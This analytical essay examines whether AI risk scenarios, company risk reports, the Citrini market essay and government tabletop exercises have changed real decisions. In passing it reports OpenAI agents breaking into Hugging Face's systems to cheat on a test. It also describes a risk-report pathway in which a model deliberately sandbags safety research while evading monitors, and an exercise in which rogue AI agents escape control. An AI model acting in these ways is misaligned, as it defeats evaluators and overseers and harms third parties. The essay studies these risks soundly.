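The disagreement depends partly on how a new competitor affects everyone else. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company leads the race and 60% if a rival does. Roger Dearnaley used similar figures to defend Anthropic in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If the company has a one-in-three chance of taking the lead, entering the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry and lowers both figures by ten percentage points, the overall chance falls to about 57%, which is worse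 than if the company had stayed out.

Founders can easily overlook that effect on their rivals. They can also easily believe they would be more careful than anyone else, so a frightening scenario about one laboratory can lead founders to start several more.

### What persuaded Anthropic to slow down

According to Fortune (2026), in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. In October it filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone and that its business depended on using AI to improve AI. Yet on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model without waiting for its competitors.

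In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down, and neither is a published scenario. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test.

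The incident did little damage, but Amodei imagined a more capable group of agents equally willing to attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every leading AI company to act as if the incident had happened to it. His short scenario starts from a real event, like Vance's warning about small-town water plants after Mythos. Executives at a rival company could use Amodei's scenario to ask which of their own safeguards would have stopped the agents.

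Amodei also explains why he thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023. Models then were too weak to show how powerful AI might go wrong, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thinks even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. In the cost-loss rule, this is an increase in e, the share of the loss that a precaution would prevent. A pause could therefore be justified in 2026 but not in 2023, even if the probability of disaster had stayed the same.

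Amodei's employees may also have influenced him. He uses the phrase "pacing the frontier" for his goal and links it to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by employees of AI companies. Sutskever, who ten years earlier had argued for less openness as AI got closer, signed the statement. He now wanted tools for slowing the development of the riskiest capabilities to be in place before anyone needed them.

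### A six-week delay

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if necessary. Amodei said no incident had prompted it and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

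The AI Futures Project estimates that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, assuming the company's other research continues in the meantime. Anthropic also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve future ones. Lifland expects this shorter wait to matter more if the company keeps it up, because it would apply to every new model and slow AI's acceleration of AI research. In his team's model, it postpones the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the team expects would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

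The number of days does not fully measure the value of the pretraining delay. If thieves would have stolen the model in November but could not in January, the six-week delay was useful even though the capabilities arrived at almost the same time.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic gave up anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Dearnaley pointed out that, according to Amodei's essay, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. That move would be harder to explain as part of a normal training schedule.

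In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic listed in November, and Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks later. The shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, so investors evidently did not regard the announcement as a serious loss.

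Anthropic delayed the training because of what it expected from its next model, the clearest recent case of an AI company acting on what might happen. But the company based that expectation on its own research and on incidents, and nothing in Amodei's stated reasons suggests that a published story such as *AI 2027* influenced the decision.

OpenAI also changed some of its safety practices in 2026, after incidents involving its own systems and an outside review of them. After an incident, managers know which safeguard failed and can start by fixing it, so they need less persuading than someone who has only read about a fictional company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes. Still, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives increasingly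 thought they could not safely slow the race on their own.

### Risk reports as tailored scenarios

AI companies also write scenarios about their own models, though they don't usually call them that. In a risk report, a company describes how one of its models could cause a disaster and argues about how likely each step is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins one of its main sections with a threat model, a general account of how harm could arise. It then sets out specific pathways to that harm and eight claims about whether Anthropic's models could follow them.

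One pathway is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. For example, a model helping with safety research inside Anthropic might make small mistakes that are hard to notice. To assess the danger, the company has to ask whether the model has any tendency to do this, whether it could hide it, and whether people or monitoring software would catch it. The last answer depends on the company as well as the model, because the same model might be safe at one laboratory and dangerous at another that checks its work less carefully.

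These questions are much more closely tied to decisions than *AI 2027* is. If the company finds that its monitoring would miss sandbagging, it can improve the monitoring or keep the model away from safety research. The August report covers precautions such as isolating models during tests, checking code before anyone uses it, and protecting the model weights.

Anthropic describes risks as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely", but a manager deciding whether another safeguard is worth adding needs something closer to a number. The company also has an interest in finding that its models are safe enough to use. Its assessment includes a review by Claude, its own AI model, but a reader who distrusts the company will want a more independent opinion.

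METR examined the evidence that Anthropic used in an earlier report to show that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. By then, models were scoring so highly on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer very informative, so the company relied heavily on a survey of its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that one respondent had never directly answered the question for which Anthropic was citing the survey.

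The conditions of these reviews have varied widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it but did neither. The company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei committed to this in September and compared the arrangement to having supervisors work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot.

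### A threshold that a forecast can cross

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained pace reached before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

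Because the threshold uses the word "expect", a forecast can meet it before any measurement does. Most triggers apply only after an event has happened, such as a government order to shut down an AI supplier. A company that needs months to prepare may have to act before then.

The public record of how Anthropic crossed this threshold comes from the company's own documents, METR's work, and two commentaries, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

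| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports publicly that AI is speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR estimates that the models are improving about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
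| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met because of its expected future models and overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

The August statement was less informative than it could have been. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk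 of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a real danger if the goal is to slow the race.

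Because the measurements are so uncertain, the company itself judges when it has reached the threshold. Anthropic used that discretion to declare the threshold met early. Another company could expect slower progress under the same wording. Anthropic had also revised the threshold earlier in the year.

Anthropic also had a legal reason to be frank in November, since a company about to sell shares can get into trouble for hiding a known risk from investors. And a declaration changes nothing unless a commitment follows. The 14-day wait is the most plausible candidate for such a commitment, because it targets AI that improves AI and Anthropic announced it 20 days later. Amodei presented the wait as a small first step towards a legal speed limit.

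### Rehearsing the day after a disaster

In October 2026 Axios reported that senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were rehearsing what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely one was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major incident within 6 to 12 months.

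According to the summary in Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), the rehearsals dealt with how the public and politicians might turn on the companies. The planners assumed that people would blame the industry however the crisis began, and that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly but struggle. The companies put much of their effort into briefing members of Congress. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's exercises cover a range of possibilities, none of which it treats as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

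On this account, the rehearsals were mostly about managing the backlash. The companies may well run other exercises on stopping an attack or restoring services, which would interest political reporters less. Knowing what the executives decided afterwards would help to settle whether they were trying to prevent harm. A new procedure for shutting down a model would suggest that they were, but a list of sympathetic senators to call would suggest otherwise.

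Thinking about the backlash could still make a company more careful. The invented AI laboratory from earlier can spend 20 million dollars to isolate its training runs and prevent a loss of 500 million, so its threshold is 4%. Suppose its executives learn from a rehearsal that a disaster would also bring new laws and lawsuits that cost the company 4.5 billion. The preventable loss rises to 5 billion and the threshold falls to 0.4%. But if they also learn how to reduce the political damage to 500 million, the threshold rises to 2%, and the company has less reason to prevent the disaster.

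In *The Day After 2*, the communication researcher Sean Lawson (2026) thinks the companies are repeating a script that American cybersecurity policy has followed for 30 years. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless the scenario frightens it into acting first. Journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat. Lawson regards such exercises as a kind of marketing, in this case to Congress.

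Lawson traces the name to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND later turned "the day after" into a formal planning method. In a 1996 RAND study, participants faced an invented crisis in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson notes that when the United States was at war with Iran in 2026, cyberattacks were the least effective of Iran's responses. He accepts that planning for disasters is useful and that some war games are serious research.

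The best reply to him is that the warnings of 2026 draw on real events as well as fiction. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Mythos found flaws in widely used software. These events show that AI systems can carry out parts of the attack in the companies' scenario, and that they sometimes do so against their developers' wishes. They don't show that a blackout is coming within a year, and executives who call it inevitable claim far more than the evidence supports.

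Thirty years of failed predictions are a good reason to distrust that claim, but a disaster can be worth preparing for even if it isn't inevitable. If the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack were 2% a year, the chance of going 30 years without one would be 55%. Yet the chance of at least one in the next five years would be almost 10%, far above the 1% at which the energy ministry should buy its manual backup controls.

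## What have AI scenarios changed among investors and other firms?

An investor who finds a scenario convincing can sell shares within seconds, usually without asking anyone, while a ministry or an AI laboratory needs much longer to commit money. The stock market is therefore a good place to look for evidence that a published story can change decisions on its own. In February 2026, a story about AI wrecking the American economy spread widely over a weekend, and the shares of many companies in the story fell sharply that Monday.

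### The Citrini scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini Research, 2026) appeared on Sunday 22 February. Its main author was James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, and the idea came from his co-author, the investor Alap Shah. They called it "a scenario, not a prediction" and wrote it as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the scenario, American unemployment is 10.2% by that date, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

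In the scenario, the trouble starts with software companies. Their customers could realistically use AI to write their own programs, so they bargain harder. One salesperson expects to raise a customer's price by 5% and ends up giving a 30% discount. Software companies also charge per user, so when their customers cut 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences. The software companies respond by cutting their own staff and spending the savings on AI.

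Consumers then hand their shopping to AI agents, which compare every price and don't stick to one app. Delivery services, travel sites and insurers that relied on customers renewing without comparing prices lose income. The agents also avoid card fees of 2–3% by paying with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value.

Meanwhile, laid-off white-collar workers spend less. The top 10% of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so in the story a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. Companies that sell to these people lose revenue and replace more staff with AI. Software companies default on loans from private lenders, which hurts the life insurers that funded the loans. By mid-2028, investors are starting to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market.

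Citrini describes this as a feedback loop "with no natural brake". Companies would cut spending on new technology in an ordinary recession, but in this scenario they don't, because the technology replaces wages. For example, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

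This is a transition scenario, and it is already largely tailored to its readers. In it, for example, American Express suffers because its well-paid customers lose their jobs and because AI agents avoid its fees. A shareholder could see at once how the scenario would affect her. Investors can also profit from correctly predicting such a crisis, whereas no trade would pay off after an AI takeover that killed everyone.

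### What happened on Monday

On 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq Composite 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7%. Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini’s AI Scenario?* attributes a $300 billion loss in market value to the essay. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggests that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

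Citrini's scenario can explain only part of the fall in stocks, because investors had plenty of other bad news. On Saturday President Trump had announced he would raise a new worldwide tariff from 10% to 15%, and on Monday morning he threatened more. A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in code was hurting the shares of cybersecurity companies. Blue Owl, a private lender, had restricted withdrawals the week before. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), an Associated Press report, explains the day without mentioning Citrini.

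For weeks before the essay, investors had also been selling shares in companies that AI might hurt. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, more than it did after the essay. Fortune (2026) reported that the software company AppLovin lost almost a fifth of its value that day, despite reporting higher profits than analysts expected.

The timing within the day doesn't show whether the essay caused the fall. In *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, Sosnick (2026) was surprised that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before AI fears took hold. The essay had been public since Sunday, so if it caused the fall, many traders must have heard of it, or begun to worry that others had, only after trading started. That is plausible for something spreading on social media. But the tariff increase was also already known by then, apart from the new threats.

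A fall in share prices around the time a scenario is published can be misleading evidence of the scenario's influence. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, the day after Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs, when share prices were collapsing around the world in one of the worst market panics in years. Someone who knew only the publication date and the share prices might wrongly conclude that *AI 2027* had caused the panic.

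### Did the companies in the story fall further?

If the essay itself moved prices, the companies it named should have fallen more than similar companies it didn't name. The table compares some of them, using closing prices from investingLive (2026) and *Stock Market Update* (2026), a report by the news service Briefing.com. The figures for ServiceNow and Salesforce, from Deep News' *Software and Payment Stocks Decline in U.S. Market*, appear to be from before the market closed.

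| Type of business | Named in the essay | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Private lending and buyouts | KKR −8.9%, Blue Owl −3.4% | Ares −7.0% |
| Banks and cards | Capital One −8.8%, American Express −7.2%, Mastercard −5.7%, Visa −4.6% | PNC −5.2% |
| Online shopping, delivery and travel | DoorDash −6.6% | Expedia −7.4%, Shopify −7.0%, Chewy −6.6% |
| Business software | Salesforce −5.3%, ServiceNow −4.3% | Datadog −11.3%, CrowdStrike −9.9%, Snowflake −8.7% |

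There is no clear sign that being named made a company's shares fall further. However, the unnamed companies in this comparison come from reports of the day's biggest losers, which leave out similar companies that barely moved, so the comparison overstates how far unnamed companies fell. A broad software fund is a better comparison, and it fell 4.7%, about as much as ServiceNow and Salesforce.

The card companies' share prices are the best evidence that the essay mattered. Citrini had written that American Express would suffer most and that Visa would recover some of its losses because it was better placed to handle stablecoins. On the day, American Express fell further than Mastercard, and Mastercard further than Visa. Briefing.com attributed the falls in payment shares to fears that AI would reduce spending by people with high incomes, which is Citrini's argument. But three companies' shares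 can easily fall in a given order by chance, and Capital One fell more than any of them.

Comparing named companies with unnamed ones also misses any effect on whole industries. Citrini didn't mention Expedia, but it wrote that travel booking sites would be among the first businesses hurt, so an investor who believed the story had good reason to sell Expedia shares too. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) noted that the losses were concentrated in the sectors the scenario described. A proper test would compare every company in those industries with companies in some industries Citrini didn't mention, and adjust for how fast each company's share price had already been falling.

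IBM, which did not appear in the story, fell the most of these large companies. It dropped 13.1%, its worst day in 25 years according to The Edge Singapore. Briefing.com attributed the fall to news that Anthropic's Claude could help modernize programs written in COBOL, a decades-old language that many banks still use. IBM sells that kind of work, so investors were reacting to a product rather than to a story about 2028.

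### What an event study can separate

In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) tried to measure how investors responded to this kind of product news. The study covers eight companies, including IBM, that sell services for old computer systems; 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may rely on such systems; and a control group of seven software and infrastructure companies.

Gong estimated how each share normally moves when the control group moves, and counted only the difference between the actual and expected moves as the "abnormal" return. If a share usually moves one for one with the control group, and it falls 10% on a day when the control group falls 4%, its abnormal return is −6%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of these daily returns over several days.

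Gong dates the main event to 24 February, but the main window runs from the trading day before to the trading day after, so it includes Monday, the day of the Citrini sell-off. Gong also reports a shorter window that excludes Monday. Subtracting the shorter window's result from the main window's gives the result for Monday alone.

| Group | 23–25 February | 24–25 February | Monday 23 February alone |
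|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers of services for old systems | −6.39% | −0.92% | −5.47 points |
| Banks, insurers and payment companies | −2.61% | +0.26% | −2.87 points |

Nearly all of the effect occurred on Monday, when investors were reacting to the COBOL news, the Citrini essay and the tariffs at once, so the study cannot separate their effects. This is harder still because the control group includes ServiceNow and Salesforce, which Citrini named, and other software companies whose shares fell that day. Any fear that affected software and the other groups equally would not appear in the results.

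The banks, insurers and payment companies in the second row did worse than the control group on Monday. Cheaper COBOL modernization doesn't explain that well, because it should help banks that run on old programs. A story in which cardholders lose their jobs and stop paying their mortgages explains it better. The tariffs could also explain it, if investors expected them to slow the economy.

### How long the falls lasted

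In late April, shares of Visa, Mastercard and American Express were all still down by double digits for the year (24/7 Wall St., *Visa, Mastercard, American Express Are Down by Double Digits in 2026*, 2026). American Express had fallen the most, even though its first-quarter profit of $4.28 a share beat analysts' forecast of $3.99.

American Express shares closed at about $346 on the Friday before the Citrini essay and $321 on the Monday after it. By mid-June they had recovered a little over half of that loss. *BTIG Research Reaffirms Sell Rating for American Express (NYSE:AXP)* (Edgeman, 2026) puts an analyst's $285 target 15.06% below the latest price, which implies a price of about $336. If traders had simply panicked, the shares might have fully recovered by then. But four months of earnings reports, AI releases and economic news also affected the price, so nobody can tell how much of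 the remaining gap was due to the essay.

Even on Monday, investors as a group need not have changed their minds much. In the story, the S&P 500 approaches 8,000 and then falls 38% to about 4,960, which is 28% below its level on the Friday before the essay. Suppose investors considered only two outcomes, this one and the index keeping its Friday value, and cared only about the probability-weighted average. A fall of 1.04% would then mean they had raised the probability of the crisis by 1.04/28, or just under four percentage points. If the tariffs caused half of the fall, the increase was under two points.

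Investors who sold shares because of the essay changed a decision in the sense used here, since they committed their money differently. But other investors bought those shares, and some may have done so because they thought the essay was nonsense.

### The authors' own money

Van Geelen told a reporter that he "wouldn't have made it free" if he had expected the essay to move prices. According to Oninvest, he said it had reached investors who were already worried about what AI would do to existing companies. This is believable, since the selling had begun weeks earlier, but it is also a convenient explanation for him because people were blaming him for a market fall.

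Oninvest also reports that Citrini's own model portfolio was not designed for the crisis he had described. This may be consistent with taking the scenario seriously. Under the cost-loss rule described earlier, a disaster can be worth thinking about and still be too unlikely to justify rearranging an entire portfolio. Shah, however, confirmed that his hedge fund had bet against companies it expected AI to disrupt, so it stood to gain if their shares fell.

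### Is the feedback loop plausible?

Many economists and analysts disliked the essay. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought "very little is based on sound macroeconomics", and the blogger Noah Smith, who called the essay a scary bedtime story.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes the most detailed reply, which came from the trading firm Citadel Securities four days after the essay. Frank Flight, who wrote the reply, pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year before and that daily use of AI at work was stable. These figures are less damaging to the essay than they look, because software job postings don't collapse until late 2026 in Citrini's scenario, in which Citrini also wrote that in February the loops "have not begun".

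Flight also argued that if companies tried to automate white-collar work very quickly, they would need far more computing power, and its price would rise. Once computing cost more than a worker for a given task, they would stop replacing workers, which would slow the loop. He added that the money a company saves on wages goes to customers as lower prices or to owners as profits, which the owners spend, invest or pay tax on. Total demand would therefore collapse only if wages collapsed and the owners spent almost nothing.

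This is probably the weakest point in Citrini's chain, though demand could still fall for a while if the owners were slow to spend. It is also possible that workers would fare very badly for a few decades without the economy collapsing. Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, pointed to Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person grew while wages stagnated.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economics paper that cites Shah, turns a version of the loop into a formal model. Each company decides how much of its workforce to replace with AI. It keeps everything it saves, but the loss from its former workers' reduced spending is spread over all the companies in the sector. Suppose there are ten identical companies, and replacing one worker saves a company $40,000 but costs the sector $60,000 in lost profit. The company bears a tenth of that loss, or $6,000, so it gains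 $34,000. Its nine rivals lose $54,000 between them, leaving the sector $20,000 worse off.

In the basic version of the model, the companies' owners spend nothing on the sector's output. That is close to the assumption Flight disputed, so the model can't show that Citrini was right about the economy.

However, the model suggests that warnings would not stop companies from automating too much, because the companies in it already foresee the fall in demand and do so anyway. A manager who believed every word of Citrini's essay would still gain $34,000 by replacing the worker. She might even automate sooner, to save money before her customers had less to spend. Only something that changed what the company gains or loses, such as a tax on automation, would give her a reason to stop.

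Ken Griffin, who founded Citadel Securities, has moved closer to Citrini's premise about what AI can do, but not to its conclusion that the economy would collapse. In January he had dismissed as hype a forecast that half of entry-level jobs would disappear within five years. By May, according to Fortune (2026), he was warning that AI was automating work that people had thought advanced degrees would protect.

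### Which AI risks do investors pay attention to?

One Monday's trading is weak evidence of how investors normally treat AI risk. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) covers the ten years from 2016 to 2025. A risk is "priced" if investors demand a higher average return for holding shares exposed to it. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from those years, used software to sort them into topics, and matched the topics to seven categories of risk. She then measured how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in the amount of news in a category.

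Only four categories of news produced a usable measure, and only one of them, misinformation, was reliably linked to differences in share returns. After adjusting for other known influences, shares that rose most with news about misinformation earned about half a percentage point more per month than those that rose least. That is a large difference, roughly 6 percentage points a year.

The "misinformation" label is misleading, though, because the peaks in that news mostly reflected AI policy, such as the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen suggests that investors were responding to how clear the rules looked, and that companies that invest heavily are the most sensitive to this.

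Investors did not reliably price socioeconomic and environmental harm, the category that includes job losses. It also includes energy use and pollution, so effects on different companies may have cancelled out. Shen had no testable measure for the category closest to a takeover scenario, the safety and failure of AI systems. The results therefore give no sign that investors were pricing in the risk of an AI takeover, though they may still have thought one possible. The data end two months before Citrini's essay, so they can't show whether it changed anything.

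*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) instead compares share prices around the release of major AI models. It ranks companies by how closely their share prices have recently moved with a measure of how well AI is doing, then compares the top and bottom of the ranking. The results support using that ranking as a sign of how sensitive a company is to important AI developments. Model releases are easier to study than an essay because there are many of them, so researchers can average out whatever else happened on each day.

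### Did the companies themselves do anything?

A fall in a company's share price reflects investors' decisions and doesn't immediately change the company's prices, staff or suppliers. But Citrini's essay suggests how it could lead the company to make changes. In the story, share prices fall by 40–60%, boards demand answers, and managers cut staff and buy AI. If real boards reacted this way, a scenario that lowered share prices could help bring about the layoffs it described, even if no manager had read it.

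Several companies announced layoffs around that time, and Prof G Media thought these made Citrini's claims seem less like science fiction. eBay cut 6% of its staff in the same week. Block, a payments company the essay doesn't mention, cut more than 40% of its staff, and its shares jumped 25%. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI tools and smaller teams, and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

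The essay is very unlikely to have caused these cuts. Block could hardly have decided which 4,000 people to dismiss within four days of reading it, and Dorsey gave a different reason. Investors had sold shares in payment companies on Monday because they feared mass layoffs, yet Block's shares jumped a few days later when it made its own. Both reactions make sense if each company gains from its own layoffs and loses from those at other companies, as in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

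Salesforce, one of the companies Citrini named, replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI in 2025, before the essay was published. American Express is the best test of whether a frightening story changed a company's plans, because Citrini gave it such a prominent role. In April, American Express's chief executive, Stephen Squeri, repeated the company's earlier forecast of 9–10% revenue growth for the year. This suggests he was not alarmed, though he may have changed less visible plans, such as how the company deals with AI shopping agents.

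Executives generally seem to have expected something much milder than Citrini's crisis. Prof G Media cites a survey of business leaders in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who thought AI would reduce employment by about 0.7% over three years. With those expectations, most would have had little reason to prepare for a collapse in demand. But such surveys record beliefs rather than plans, and an executive who expects few job losses overall may still be planning many at her own company.

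Annual reports have a similar limit. Companies have a legal reason to list anything that could go wrong, so a new paragraph about AI may show only legal caution. In a small test of how much such texts reveal, Gong's study scored each company by how often its official filings used terms such as "COBOL", "mainframe" and "technical debt". The score did not clearly predict which shares fell most in late February. Whether a company sold services for old systems predicted the falls better, though with 31 companies even that result was borderline.

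Insurance contracts would be better evidence, because an insurer gives up business when it excludes a risk or charges more to cover it, and the change can be dated. Such a change would also affect customers' decisions. Suppose the payroll firm's policy covers half of its losses from a shutdown of its AI supplier, and the insurer removes that cover at the next renewal. The firm now bears twice as much of the loss, so a precaution becomes worth buying at half the previous probability of a shutdown. Its managers might then sign a standby contract, even though no scenario had persuaded them to consider one.

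## Do AI crisis exercises change what participants do afterwards?

Unlike people who only read about an AI crisis, participants in a tabletop exercise have to make decisions in front of colleagues, before they know what happens next. A participant may discover that she doesn't know who could order a power company to disconnect its computers, or that another official expected her to give that order.

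Exercises might therefore influence real decisions more than stories do. But the choices made in them are pretend, and participants can learn a great deal and agree on sensible recommendations that no one later funds.

### A crisis in two turns

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe three sessions that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. They ran one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, using RAND's "Day After" planning method. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

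In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company means admitting that the government failed to supervise it. But ministers at least have a company they could pressure, for example to restrict who uses the model.

In the second turn, an open-weight competitor appears with the same capabilities and few safeguards. Restricting FlowGPT no longer achieves much because the criminals can download the other model, and the ministers lose the leverage they had in the first turn.

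The second turn reveals which plans depend on one company's cooperation. The energy ministry from the earlier examples might respond to the first turn by asking the developer to block requests about electricity grids, but that would be useless in the second turn. Manual backup controls would help in both turns.

Participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the ministers could not decide what to protect first. They also had no independent way to evaluate the model and had to rely on what its developer told them.

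When the payroll firm tailored its scenario, it needed a trigger for reconsidering and an estimate of its own losses, which correspond to the first two gaps. A generic scenario can't supply either, but an official who goes back to work knowing they are missing could commission both.

Some of the other findings followed partly from the scenario's design. The designers made the fictional government depend on the developer for information, and participants concluded that governments need other sources. The gap in exposure assessments is more informative, if the officials were describing their real agencies.

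Shamir and colleagues' published summary describes what the participants wanted but mentions no assessment or threshold that a government adopted afterwards. The exercises drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report and the findings came out in July of that year, so there was probably little time for anyone to act.

### RAND's American exercises

In a similar American exercise, AI agents escape human control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs that began in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the president's senior national security officials, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

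In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now taking over factories around the world.

Players wanted to prepare for a military move around Taiwan if they suspected China was responsible, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if they suspected a rogue AI. They didn't think a government could do both. They also looked for measures that would be useful regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. By the second turn, players in every run wanted a back channel for talking to China about rogue AI, but the channel would have to exist before the crisis.

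The players' backgrounds limited what the exercises could lead to. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places across the four runs, and current or former government officials filled the other 17. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. An analyst may learn a lot from playing the secretary of state, but she has no authority to make the State Department open a back channel.

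Notetakers recorded which issues the players struggled with and which capabilities and plans they asked for or seemed to need. At the end, the facilitator asked the players to reconsider their first decisions. Smith and colleagues list further runs and comparisons between scenarios as next steps, but not interviews with earlier players.

Some of these later runs may give players a capability that earlier players asked for, such as a quick way to identify an attacker. That would cheaply test whether the capability helps before a government spends money on it, but it wouldn't show whether any participant had gone back to her agency and asked for funding.

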